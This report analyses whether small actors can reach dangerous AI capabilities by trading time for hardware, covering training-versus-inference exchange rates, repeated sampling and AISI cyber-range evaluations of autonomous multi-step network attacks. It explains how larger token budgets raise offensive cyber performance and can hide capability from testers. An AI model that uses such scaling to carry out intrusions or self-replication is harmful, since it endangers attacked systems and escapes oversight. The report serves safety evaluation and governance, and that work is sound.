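# Trading time for hardware: how far small actors can reach dangerous AI capabilities

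## What does it mean to trade time for hardware?

Trading time for hardware means getting a result from an AI model with fewer or cheaper machines than a large company would use, and accepting that the result comes later. This matters for AI safety because the most capable models come from a few companies with huge data centres, and much of AI governance relies on that. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that many regulatory frameworks cover only models built with more than a set amount of computing. If a few people with an ordinary computer and some spare months could reach the same dangerous abilities, these rules would protect the public less than they seem to.

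### Training, inference and weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on billions or trillions of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the most expensive stage takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

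Inference means running the finished model after training. The model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and it writes them one at a time. Training and inference both use compute, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create a model, and inference compute is the number needed each time someone uses it.

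Training a large model takes far more computation than using it to process a million tokens. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's published description of its largest model, lists 2.8 trillion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its weights are divided into many parts, or "experts", and only a few of these are used for each token. The weights used for a token, called active parameters, number 104 billion. Each requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, excluding the extra computation for long texts, and a million tokens take about 2 × 10¹⁷. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, roughly fifty million times as much.

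Anyone who has the file of a model's weights can run the model. Many leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open source is a stricter condition. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the recipe for the training data, though running a model doesn't require it. On 1 September 2026, open models held fifth through eighth place on the index that Mozilla used, behind four closed models. Developers continue to release open models, including a one-trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

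### Why the largest models run in data centres

Large models need many chips partly because of their size. According to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026), Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes even after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, and 180 for the newer B200. Holding the weights alone would take twenty H100s or nine B200s, with almost no memory left to run the model. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends using 64 or more chips.

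The rest of the answer depends on how a model generates text. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, by the research group Epoch AI, works through the details using Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model whose trillion weights occupy 500 gigabytes. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel, and their speed is limited by how fast they can do arithmetic. In decode, they produce the output one token at a time and have to read the weights from memory again at each step, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

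A rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips can read those 500 gigabytes in a little under a millisecond. One read can serve a single person or hundreds at once, so operators group users to share each read. For requests of about 8,000 input tokens, Epoch AI calculated that the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 people share it. This sharing makes each answer cheap for a data centre. A lone user can't get the same saving but also doesn't need to serve 870 people, so the hardware a company needs to sell a model to the public is a poor guide to what one group needs to run it for itself.

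### Three different exchanges

People use the phrase "trading time for hardware" for at least three things, and the evidence for one tells us little about the others.

One way to trade time for hardware is to use a model that took less compute to train and let it do more work on each problem. The model can write out intermediate steps before it answers (a chain of thought), make many attempts from which a checker picks the best, or search through possible moves. Epoch AI lists all of these as ways to lower training compute and raise inference compute at equal performance. Distillation makes the opposite trade. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes more compute in training but less on every later use. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that each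 order of magnitude (factor of ten) of training compute saved requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

Trading time for hardware works better for some tasks than for others. Ord's Forethought essay argues that extra inference helps most on tasks where solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and where a human would also need a long time. If so, it should help more with attacks on software than with laboratory biology, because a computer can check in seconds whether code works, whereas a laboratory test may take days and needs materials.

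Running a model on slower hardware produces the same tokens and the same answer, but takes longer. A machine with a hundredth of the useful speed takes a hundred times as long. The model remains just as capable, unless the operator also shrinks its weights to fit them on the machine.

An actor can also wait, which requires no computation. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a given ability costs less each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two consequences. Through the access effect, more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance. Through the performance effect, the same spending buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects the gap to close eventually, with "meek" models catching up, because each additional dollar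 of training buys less improvement. Whether the gap closes matters less for absolute danger than it might seem. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause a catastrophe, a patient actor reaches that level whether or not the frontier has moved on. The frontier's lead helps only if defenders use it to prepare. The wait is currently short. Open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), although the best of them need far more than a home computer.

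An actor can use both extra inference and slower hardware, but the delays multiply. Suppose a frontier model finishes a task in an hour in a data centre. A weaker model might need ten times as many tokens, and a cheap machine might produce them at a hundredth of the speed. The task would then take a thousand hours, or about six weeks.

Falling prices also limit how long a slow run can be and still be worth starting. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Suppose the machines a small group can buy follow the same trend, with costs falling tenfold every two years. A job that would take ten years on today's budget would take one year if the group waited two years to start, so it would finish seven years sooner. A job that would take T years today ends at w +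 T × 10^(−w/2) if it starts after w years. For a long job, the earliest finish comes from waiting until the job would take 2/ln 10 years, or about ten months. On this trend, it therefore makes little sense to begin a computation that would take much longer than that. This is a strong assumption, since data-centre prices and home hardware costs need not fall together, but some such limit must exist as long as costs keep falling.

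### The arithmetic, and where it breaks down

Behind slow running lies a simple identity:

total compute = number of machines × useful speed × time

Useful speed is the number of calculations per second that a machine achieves in practice, which can be far below the figure on its data sheet. When Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 real runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Memory and the links between chips matter so much that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

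Using less hardware for longer is impractical for frontier training but looks much more feasible for inference, at least on paper. Ten thousand data-centre chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. A single chip would need some 800 years. The same chip could do the arithmetic for a million tokens of Kimi K3 in under nine minutes, and a machine a hundred times slower could do it in about fourteen hours.

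This trade works only on paper, because the identity leaves out four things. The first is memory, since the identity counts a machine's speed but not how much it can hold. A model of 1.56 terabytes won't fit in the memory of any ordinary computer, however long the owner is prepared to wait. Quantisation shrinks the file, and offloading keeps most of it in ordinary memory or on a disk and fetches parts as needed. Both make it possible to run the model, but more slowly. The slowdown can be severe, because decode already spends most of its time reading weights, and a disk is much slower to read than a chip's own memory.

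The identity also wrongly treats machines and time as interchangeable for work that must be done in order. Ten computers can make ten separate attempts at a problem in the time one computer takes to make one, but they can't write the tenth token of an answer before the ninth exists. Speculative decoding partly relieves this constraint. A small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks the guesses in a single pass, which by Epoch AI's account roughly triples decoding speed. The constraint also applies to data centres, so a company with a hundred thousand chips cannot finish one long chain of thought a hundred thousand times faster than a group with one chip. On a single chain, the small group's disadvantage is the difference in speed per answer, which is far smaller than the difference in hardware owned.

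Deadlines are a third problem. A flaw in a program is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it, and an intruder in a company's network has only until someone notices. Six weeks of slow computation may not matter to someone studying a copy of some software at home, but the same delay could ruin a live intrusion.

Finally, a weaker model may stop improving however long it runs. Ord wrote in the February 2025 Forethought essay that many methods of using extra inference hit plateaus, so a model at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Epoch AI likewise finds that training and inference usually substitute for each other over only a few orders of magnitude. Research and further training have raised these ceilings, and Ord noted that OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning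 model. But a person who only runs an old model for longer gets neither the research nor the training. Waiting for a better open model does get past the plateau, which is one reason to expect patient actors to combine methods.

### Small actors and dangerous capabilities

How much this matters depends on who is trading time for hardware. The poorest actor considered here is a person who uses a laptop they already own and spends nothing more. The next is a small group with a workstation that costs thousands of dollars, has more memory and better graphics cards, and can run day and night for months. Both use consumer hardware, meaning computers and graphics cards sold to the general public.

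The remaining actor is a group that rents cloud machines. Thunder Compute, a rental company, advertises data-centre chips from $1.09 an hour. Renting a hundred machines for one hour costs about the same as renting one machine for a hundred hours, so a renter is limited by money more than time and has little reason to go slowly. But the renter depends on a supplier, who may ask for a name and can close the account. The laptop and workstation users don't depend on a supplier once the weights are on the disk.

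"Dangerous capabilities" here means cyberattack, help with biological or chemical weapons, and autonomous AI research or replication. Autonomous research means that a model works on improving AI systems with little human help. Replication means that it copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats cyberattacks and weapons as forms of malicious use, and it defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Its glossary defines a capability as a task that a system can perform and how competently it does so "in specific conditions". Those conditions include running time and the number of tokens allowed, so a model that looks harmless in a short test may not look harmless in a long one.

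The same glossary defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that definition, a slow machine that repeats what a search engine offers adds little risk. The three areas also differ in how much hardware they need. Advice on a weapon may amount to a few thousand tokens, which even a very slow computer can produce overnight. An attack on a network can take many sequential steps, some of them under time pressure. AI research needs compute for experiments as well as for the model that plans them, so slow inference alone helps a small group less there. For replication, the cheaper the machines that can run a model, the more places it can copy itself to.

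## How much training compute can extra thinking at run time replace?

The amount of training compute that extra inference can replace depends on how the model uses the extra tokens and on whether anyone can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Ways to use more inference compute

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel methods. A sequential method lengthens a single chain of thought, in which the model can check and revise its earlier steps. A parallel method makes separate attempts and picks one result, using a checker or taking the most common answer. Search combines the two by extending several partial solutions, dropping the poor ones and continuing from the good ones.

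Game-playing programs relied on search long before language models did. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) examined far fewer, because one trained network proposed promising moves and another judged the resulting positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, still played much better with search than without it. Developers of language models were slower to adopt search. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say this was because early models wrote such poor answers that improving them made more sense than producing more, and because users wanted immediate replies.

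Several copies of a model can also divide a task between them. Anthropic's research tool, Claude Research, does this, and it uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. A single agent couldn't easily make good use of so many tokens, because models perform worse when they have to work from one very long text. Dividing the task avoids this because each agent reads only its own part.

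Parallel attempts suit someone with little hardware better than one might expect. A service with many customers saves time by using each read of the model's weights for several requests at once. A lone user can get some of the same saving by running many attempts at one problem at once, as long as the machine has enough spare memory. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that repeated attempts are well suited to this kind of batching.

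### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Suppose a model solves a given task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. For small p, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, which is 3,000 if the model succeeds one time in a thousand and 30,000 if it succeeds one time in ten thousand. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

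Brown and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems (SWE-bench Lite) with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But no model in the older Pythia family solved any of those problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

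The formula holds for a single task, and it overestimates success when applied to a model's average score across many tasks. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a set 2% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average score is 1%, from which the formula predicts that 300 attempts would solve 95% of the set, but they would solve only about half. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the average always errs in this direction. The error can be large in practice. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, solved an average problem from the mathematics test MATH 27% of the time. At that rate, ten attempts should solve 96% of the problems, but the success rates measured for individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of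 the 128.

Even when one of 300 attempts is right, someone has to find it. A person who needs ten minutes to check each one will take 50 hours, while a program that needs a second will take five minutes. Slow checking only costs time, but mistaken checking puts a limit on the whole method. Iyengar considers a checker that accepts a share c of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, after which the user picks one of the accepted answers at random. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that this answer is right rises towards

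cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

and never passes it. Take p = 1% again, with a checker that accepts every correct answer. If it also accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, the limit is 91%. If it accepts 1% of them, the limit is 50%, and at 10% it is 9%. More attempts don't help, because they bring in wrong answers that pass the check as fast as they bring in right ones.

The limit also depends on p, so a weak model has a lower limit than a strong one using the same checker. With the checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a limit of 92%, compared with 50% for the model that succeeds on 1%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that with imperfect tests no number of attempts lets a weak model match one attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts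 was often below ten. The harm from a wrong answer varies a lot between tasks, though. A false positive matters little to someone who can try an answer, see it fail and move on to the next, but it may ruin the whole effort for someone who gets only one chance.

Without a real checker, the user has to rely on a vote or on another model's opinion, and neither works well. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing among the answers by majority vote and with models trained to score them, but the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Adding more AI judges doesn't solve this, since their mistakes overlap. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a related test fooled at least six of eight judges.

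The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much models gain from reliable feedback on their answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Resubmitting added 25 percentage points when the models were told after each try whether they were right, and 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9 points overstate what a user without an answer key would gain, because the study gave credit if any submission was correct, and that user wouldn't know which one to keep.

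### The exchange rate

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early estimate of how much inference compute can replace training compute. Jones trained many versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, to play the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play to perform equally well by a factor of about 15 (1.18 orders of magnitude), until the search could shrink no further.

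The rule of thumb that MIRI cites came from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who looked at several techniques, including ones for language models, and estimated that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes somewhat more than one order of magnitude of extra inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their estimates. Where answers are hard to check, repeated attempts could replace at most one order of magnitude of training compute, using 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Where answers are easy to check, six orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace three of training, which is a worse rate but a much higher limit.

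Fernando Ruiloba Portilla updated the estimate in August 2026, in the analysis for MIRI cited in the previous section. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and the training compute figures from Epoch AI. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute, divided their results into eight bands by the number of tokens written, and averaged the ten best scores in each combination. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the trade at 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training compute.

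The printed token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. A rate of 1.4 would require about 2.8 million tokens, so rounding can't explain the difference. The corrected rate is very close to what Jones found for Hex, but the methods are so different that this may be a coincidence.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. Under the standard recipe for getting the most from a training budget, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then have about a third as many weights, and 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.6 times as many FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Real models often depart from the recipe, so on this test, replacing each order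 of magnitude of training compute probably takes between 0.7 and 1.2 orders of magnitude more FLOP at run time. That is less than the headline figure of 1.4, which favors the user of the smaller model.

The result has a more serious problem as advice for someone who already has a model. The groups contain different models, and newer ones tend to make use of more tokens, so moving along one of these curves means switching models as well as using more tokens. The data also become sparse when divided this finely.

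Ruiloba Portilla makes a cleaner comparison between two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train but uses only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). It scored higher at every token budget. Which model gained more from longer reasoning depended on the test. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific problems, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as steeply with extra tokens as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each slope comes from only two points, a low and a high setting for reasoning effort, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

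Ruiloba Portilla writes in the summary of the analysis that larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks. The conclusions repeat that claim but add that inference replaces training most effectively on those same tasks. The two claims conflict, and the slopes support the first. If the smaller model gains a fifth as much on SciCode from the same increase in tokens, it falls further behind as both models think longer, so by these figures substitution works worse on hard tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which the advantage of extra inference over extra training shrinks as the task gets harder and depends on a good way of scoring candidate answers.

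In *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo stopped training early and tested whether extra inference could make up the loss. In the best case, a partly trained model with extra inference matched the fully trained one with 92% less training compute, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. So experiments with quite different designs all show that extra inference can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. There is much less evidence that it can replace three, and that evidence concerns only tasks whose answers are easy to check. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis doesn't cover those tasks, since it leaves out repeated attempts with a checker.

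### Where the gains stop

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by half-year of release and found that the gains from extra tokens levelled off in every period. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before reaching their best score. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend across periods.

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table gives the average gain relative to the budget that testers normally allow. Because the budgets grew by very different factors, the last column converts each gain to a rate per tenfold increase in budget.

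| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
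| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget tested. McFadyen and colleagues describe the benchmark as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budget, but that budget was already large and they raised it by less than half. Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times as large brought almost no improvement. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the study used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early on these problems, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

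These results are consistent with Ruiloba Portilla's because the tests ran under different rules. A model may benefit from a full million tokens if it can run programs, summarise its own work and submit again, but it gains little from them if it answers each question only once. Some of the plateaus in published scores therefore reflect how testers ran the model, and a patient user can run it differently. On the institute's own cyberattack tests, most models' scores were still rising at the largest token budgets. But extra tokens did not bring older models up to the level of newer ones. The newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, and less because they used fewer tokens.

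### Why a company and a lone user choose differently

Epoch AI uses the exchange rate to derive how a developer should divide its compute between training and inference. Suppose β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. A developer that uses T for training and I for inference can then move to 10^(−βt) × T and 10^(αt) × I, for small values of t, without changing the model's performance. Total compute is lowest when such a small move leaves it unchanged, which means that αI = βT. The developer should therefore use a share α/(α + β) of its compute for training and β/(α + β) for inference.

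If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces two of inference compute, for example, a developer should put two-thirds of its compute into training. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply a rate of 1.16, which gives training 54%, and a rate of 1.4 gives it 58%. Small errors in the exchange rate barely change the split, and the two shares stay within a factor of ten of each other as long as the rate is between 0.1 and 10.

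In this rule, I stands for all the inference the model will ever do. A company that answers a billion requests pays for training once but for any extra inference per answer a billion times, so it has good reason to train more and keep each answer short. Someone with a single task pays for the extra inference once, and if they use an open-weight model, another company has already paid for the training.

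Suppose a strong model needs an hour for a task. If each tenfold cut in training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 25 times as many tokens and, at the same speed per token, about a day. A patient person can accept that, but a company would need 25 times as many chips to serve the same customers. With a hundredth of the training compute, the task would take 26 days, and with a thousandth, nearly two years. At 1.16 orders of magnitude, the last two figures fall to about nine days and four months. A two-year run would make little sense if hardware costs keep falling as fast as the previous section assumed. These estimates also assume that the same trade-off holds for such large cuts in training compute, which it may not unless answers are easy to check.

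When companies make models cheaper to run, they can also help small users. One way to do this is to give a model fewer weights and train it on more data. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. A smaller model can also make more attempts on a fixed inference budget. When Roberts and colleagues accounted for this, they found that the best model was much smaller and trained for much longer than the standard recipe recommends. They fitted their curves to 106 models with fewer than a billion weights, so applying the result to the largest models is a long extrapolation. If the result holds, a developer that trains for repeated attempts will also produce models that fit on more people's machines.

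### Reinforcement learning and the cost of long reasoning

Current models make good use of long reasoning because of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. This stage uses training compute, but much of its benefit appears only when the model then reasons at greater length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the two effects on the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. Reinforcement learning alone added 6 points. Reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28, but takes up to 30 times as much compute on every use.

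Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) used OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning compute and more inference compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so reinforcement learning compute would need to increase 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 was consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

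Ord also estimated what it would take to match a whole generation of progress, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That step took about 100 times as much compute in the earlier stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord equated this with a 1,000-fold increase in inference and therefore a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Jones's own rate, fifteenfold more inference for each tenfold increase in training compute, gives only a 225-fold increase in inference, so reinforcement learning would need to grow about 50,000-fold. That is still out of reach for a company that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the rest of training, so Ord's conclusion holds. Early increases took little compute only because companies started from almost nothing. Ord expects most gains to come now from longer reasoning, which takes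 extra compute every time the model is used.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreeing that for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra inference often seems the more efficient choice. But it considered the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, there were few data points, and methods have probably improved since. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope, which would be enough to close the gap Ord measured. Reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, which the rates in Ord's comparison don't capture.

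Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the number of tokens per task is rising partly because models think longer about the same problems and partly because they take on larger jobs. A job that takes a person a week involves more steps than one that takes an hour, whoever does it, so its higher token count doesn't mean that inference has replaced training.

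Epoch AI's main objection was that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, by its rough estimate five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Ord's recurring cost is thus real for the newest abilities but shrinks quickly for any given one. The fall may slow, because models below some size probably can't be good agents however they are trained. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of a benchmark score may fall faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure.

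## Do longer runs let a model do more dangerous things?

Longer runs let models carry out longer and harder cyberattacks, at least in simulations, and the newest models gain the most. There is much less evidence on other dangerous abilities. Most of the measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses two kinds of cyberattack test.

### Single skills and whole attacks

AISI's narrow task suite is a set of separate challenges where a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. A program can check the flag instantly, so these tasks give the clear feedback that extra inference needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long an expert would need for each task. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. AISI then uses these estimates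 to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate.

An attack on a company takes many such skills, used in the right order. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through without help. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts without a password and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and counts how many the model finishes.

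AISI deliberately left a route through this network for the model to find. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, while an earlier AISI paper estimated 14, so comparisons with human time are rough.

### What a larger budget adds

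In that earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance showed no sign of levelling off. An operator can get this gain by raising the token limit, which takes no technical skill. The table combines these results with AISI's later test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

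| Model | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The 59% seems to be the relative gain for Opus 4.6, since 59% more than 9.8 steps is 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI later reported. Counting steps overstates a model's progress, because later steps take longer. The best single run in the earlier paper finished 22 of the 32 steps, but a human expert would have needed only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours to get that far.

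AISI describes the gains as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount. For Opus 4.6, ten times as many tokens added about six steps, so each doubling added a little under two. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 10 to 20 million, but takes five times as many extra tokens. A patient user can keep making progress, but each further step takes longer than the last.

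The narrow suite shows the same pattern. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from tests that gave models up to 50 million tokens on AISI's tasks and 1,000 turns on Irregular's, much more than testers normally allow. A turn is one round in which the model acts and reads the result. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run with the larger budget cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run.

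Even an individual could easily afford these sums, if they had access to the model. The runs are also less demanding than their token counts suggest, because the counts include everything the model reads. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every turn, so it probably writes only a small part of the 50 million tokens itself.

When AISI tracks progress, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising this limit to 50 million lengthens the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the longest task in AISI's suite still takes an expert 12 hours, as AISI reported earlier. But results on individual tasks clearly show that more tokens help. With 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every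 attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, so a tester who kept to the usual limit would have mistaken a shortage of tokens for a lack of ability. Noam Brown argued in the 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that testers should therefore publish performance as a curve against compute, and that companies' safety frameworks should allow for realistic heavy use.

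Longer tasks also seem to have a higher minimum number of tokens. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, AISI recorded the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. This minimum rose roughly as the time a human would take to the power of 0.7 to 1, where 1 would mean exact proportion. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI adds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These figures are only a very rough guide, because they rise much faster than the fitted power implies. A 40-hour week is only 40 times as long as an hour.

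### The cheapest length for a run

A larger budget makes each attempt more likely to succeed but also more expensive. Irregular suggested comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is very high when the budget is tiny, because nearly every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, but later rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

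Log-linear scaling predicts such a curve. Suppose that successes first appear at a budget of B₀ tokens and that the success rate at a larger budget B is b × ln(B/B₀), where b is a constant. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the number of tokens per success is

B / (b × ln(B/B₀))

This is lowest when ln(B/B₀) = 1, so the best budget is about 2.7 times the smallest one that ever works. In practice, successful attempts stop early, which makes the best budget somewhat larger.

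AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If attempts use their full budgets, a success takes 40 million tokens in short runs and 167 million in long ones. Short runs therefore use fewer tokens per success on average, whether the person running the model is limited by money or by machine time. But these success rates are averages over many tasks, and the previous section showed that such averages can be misleading. Some tasks can be solved only in long runs, and someone who wants to break into one particular system can't switch to an easier task. For them, the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success depends on that system's B₀, which they don't know in advance.

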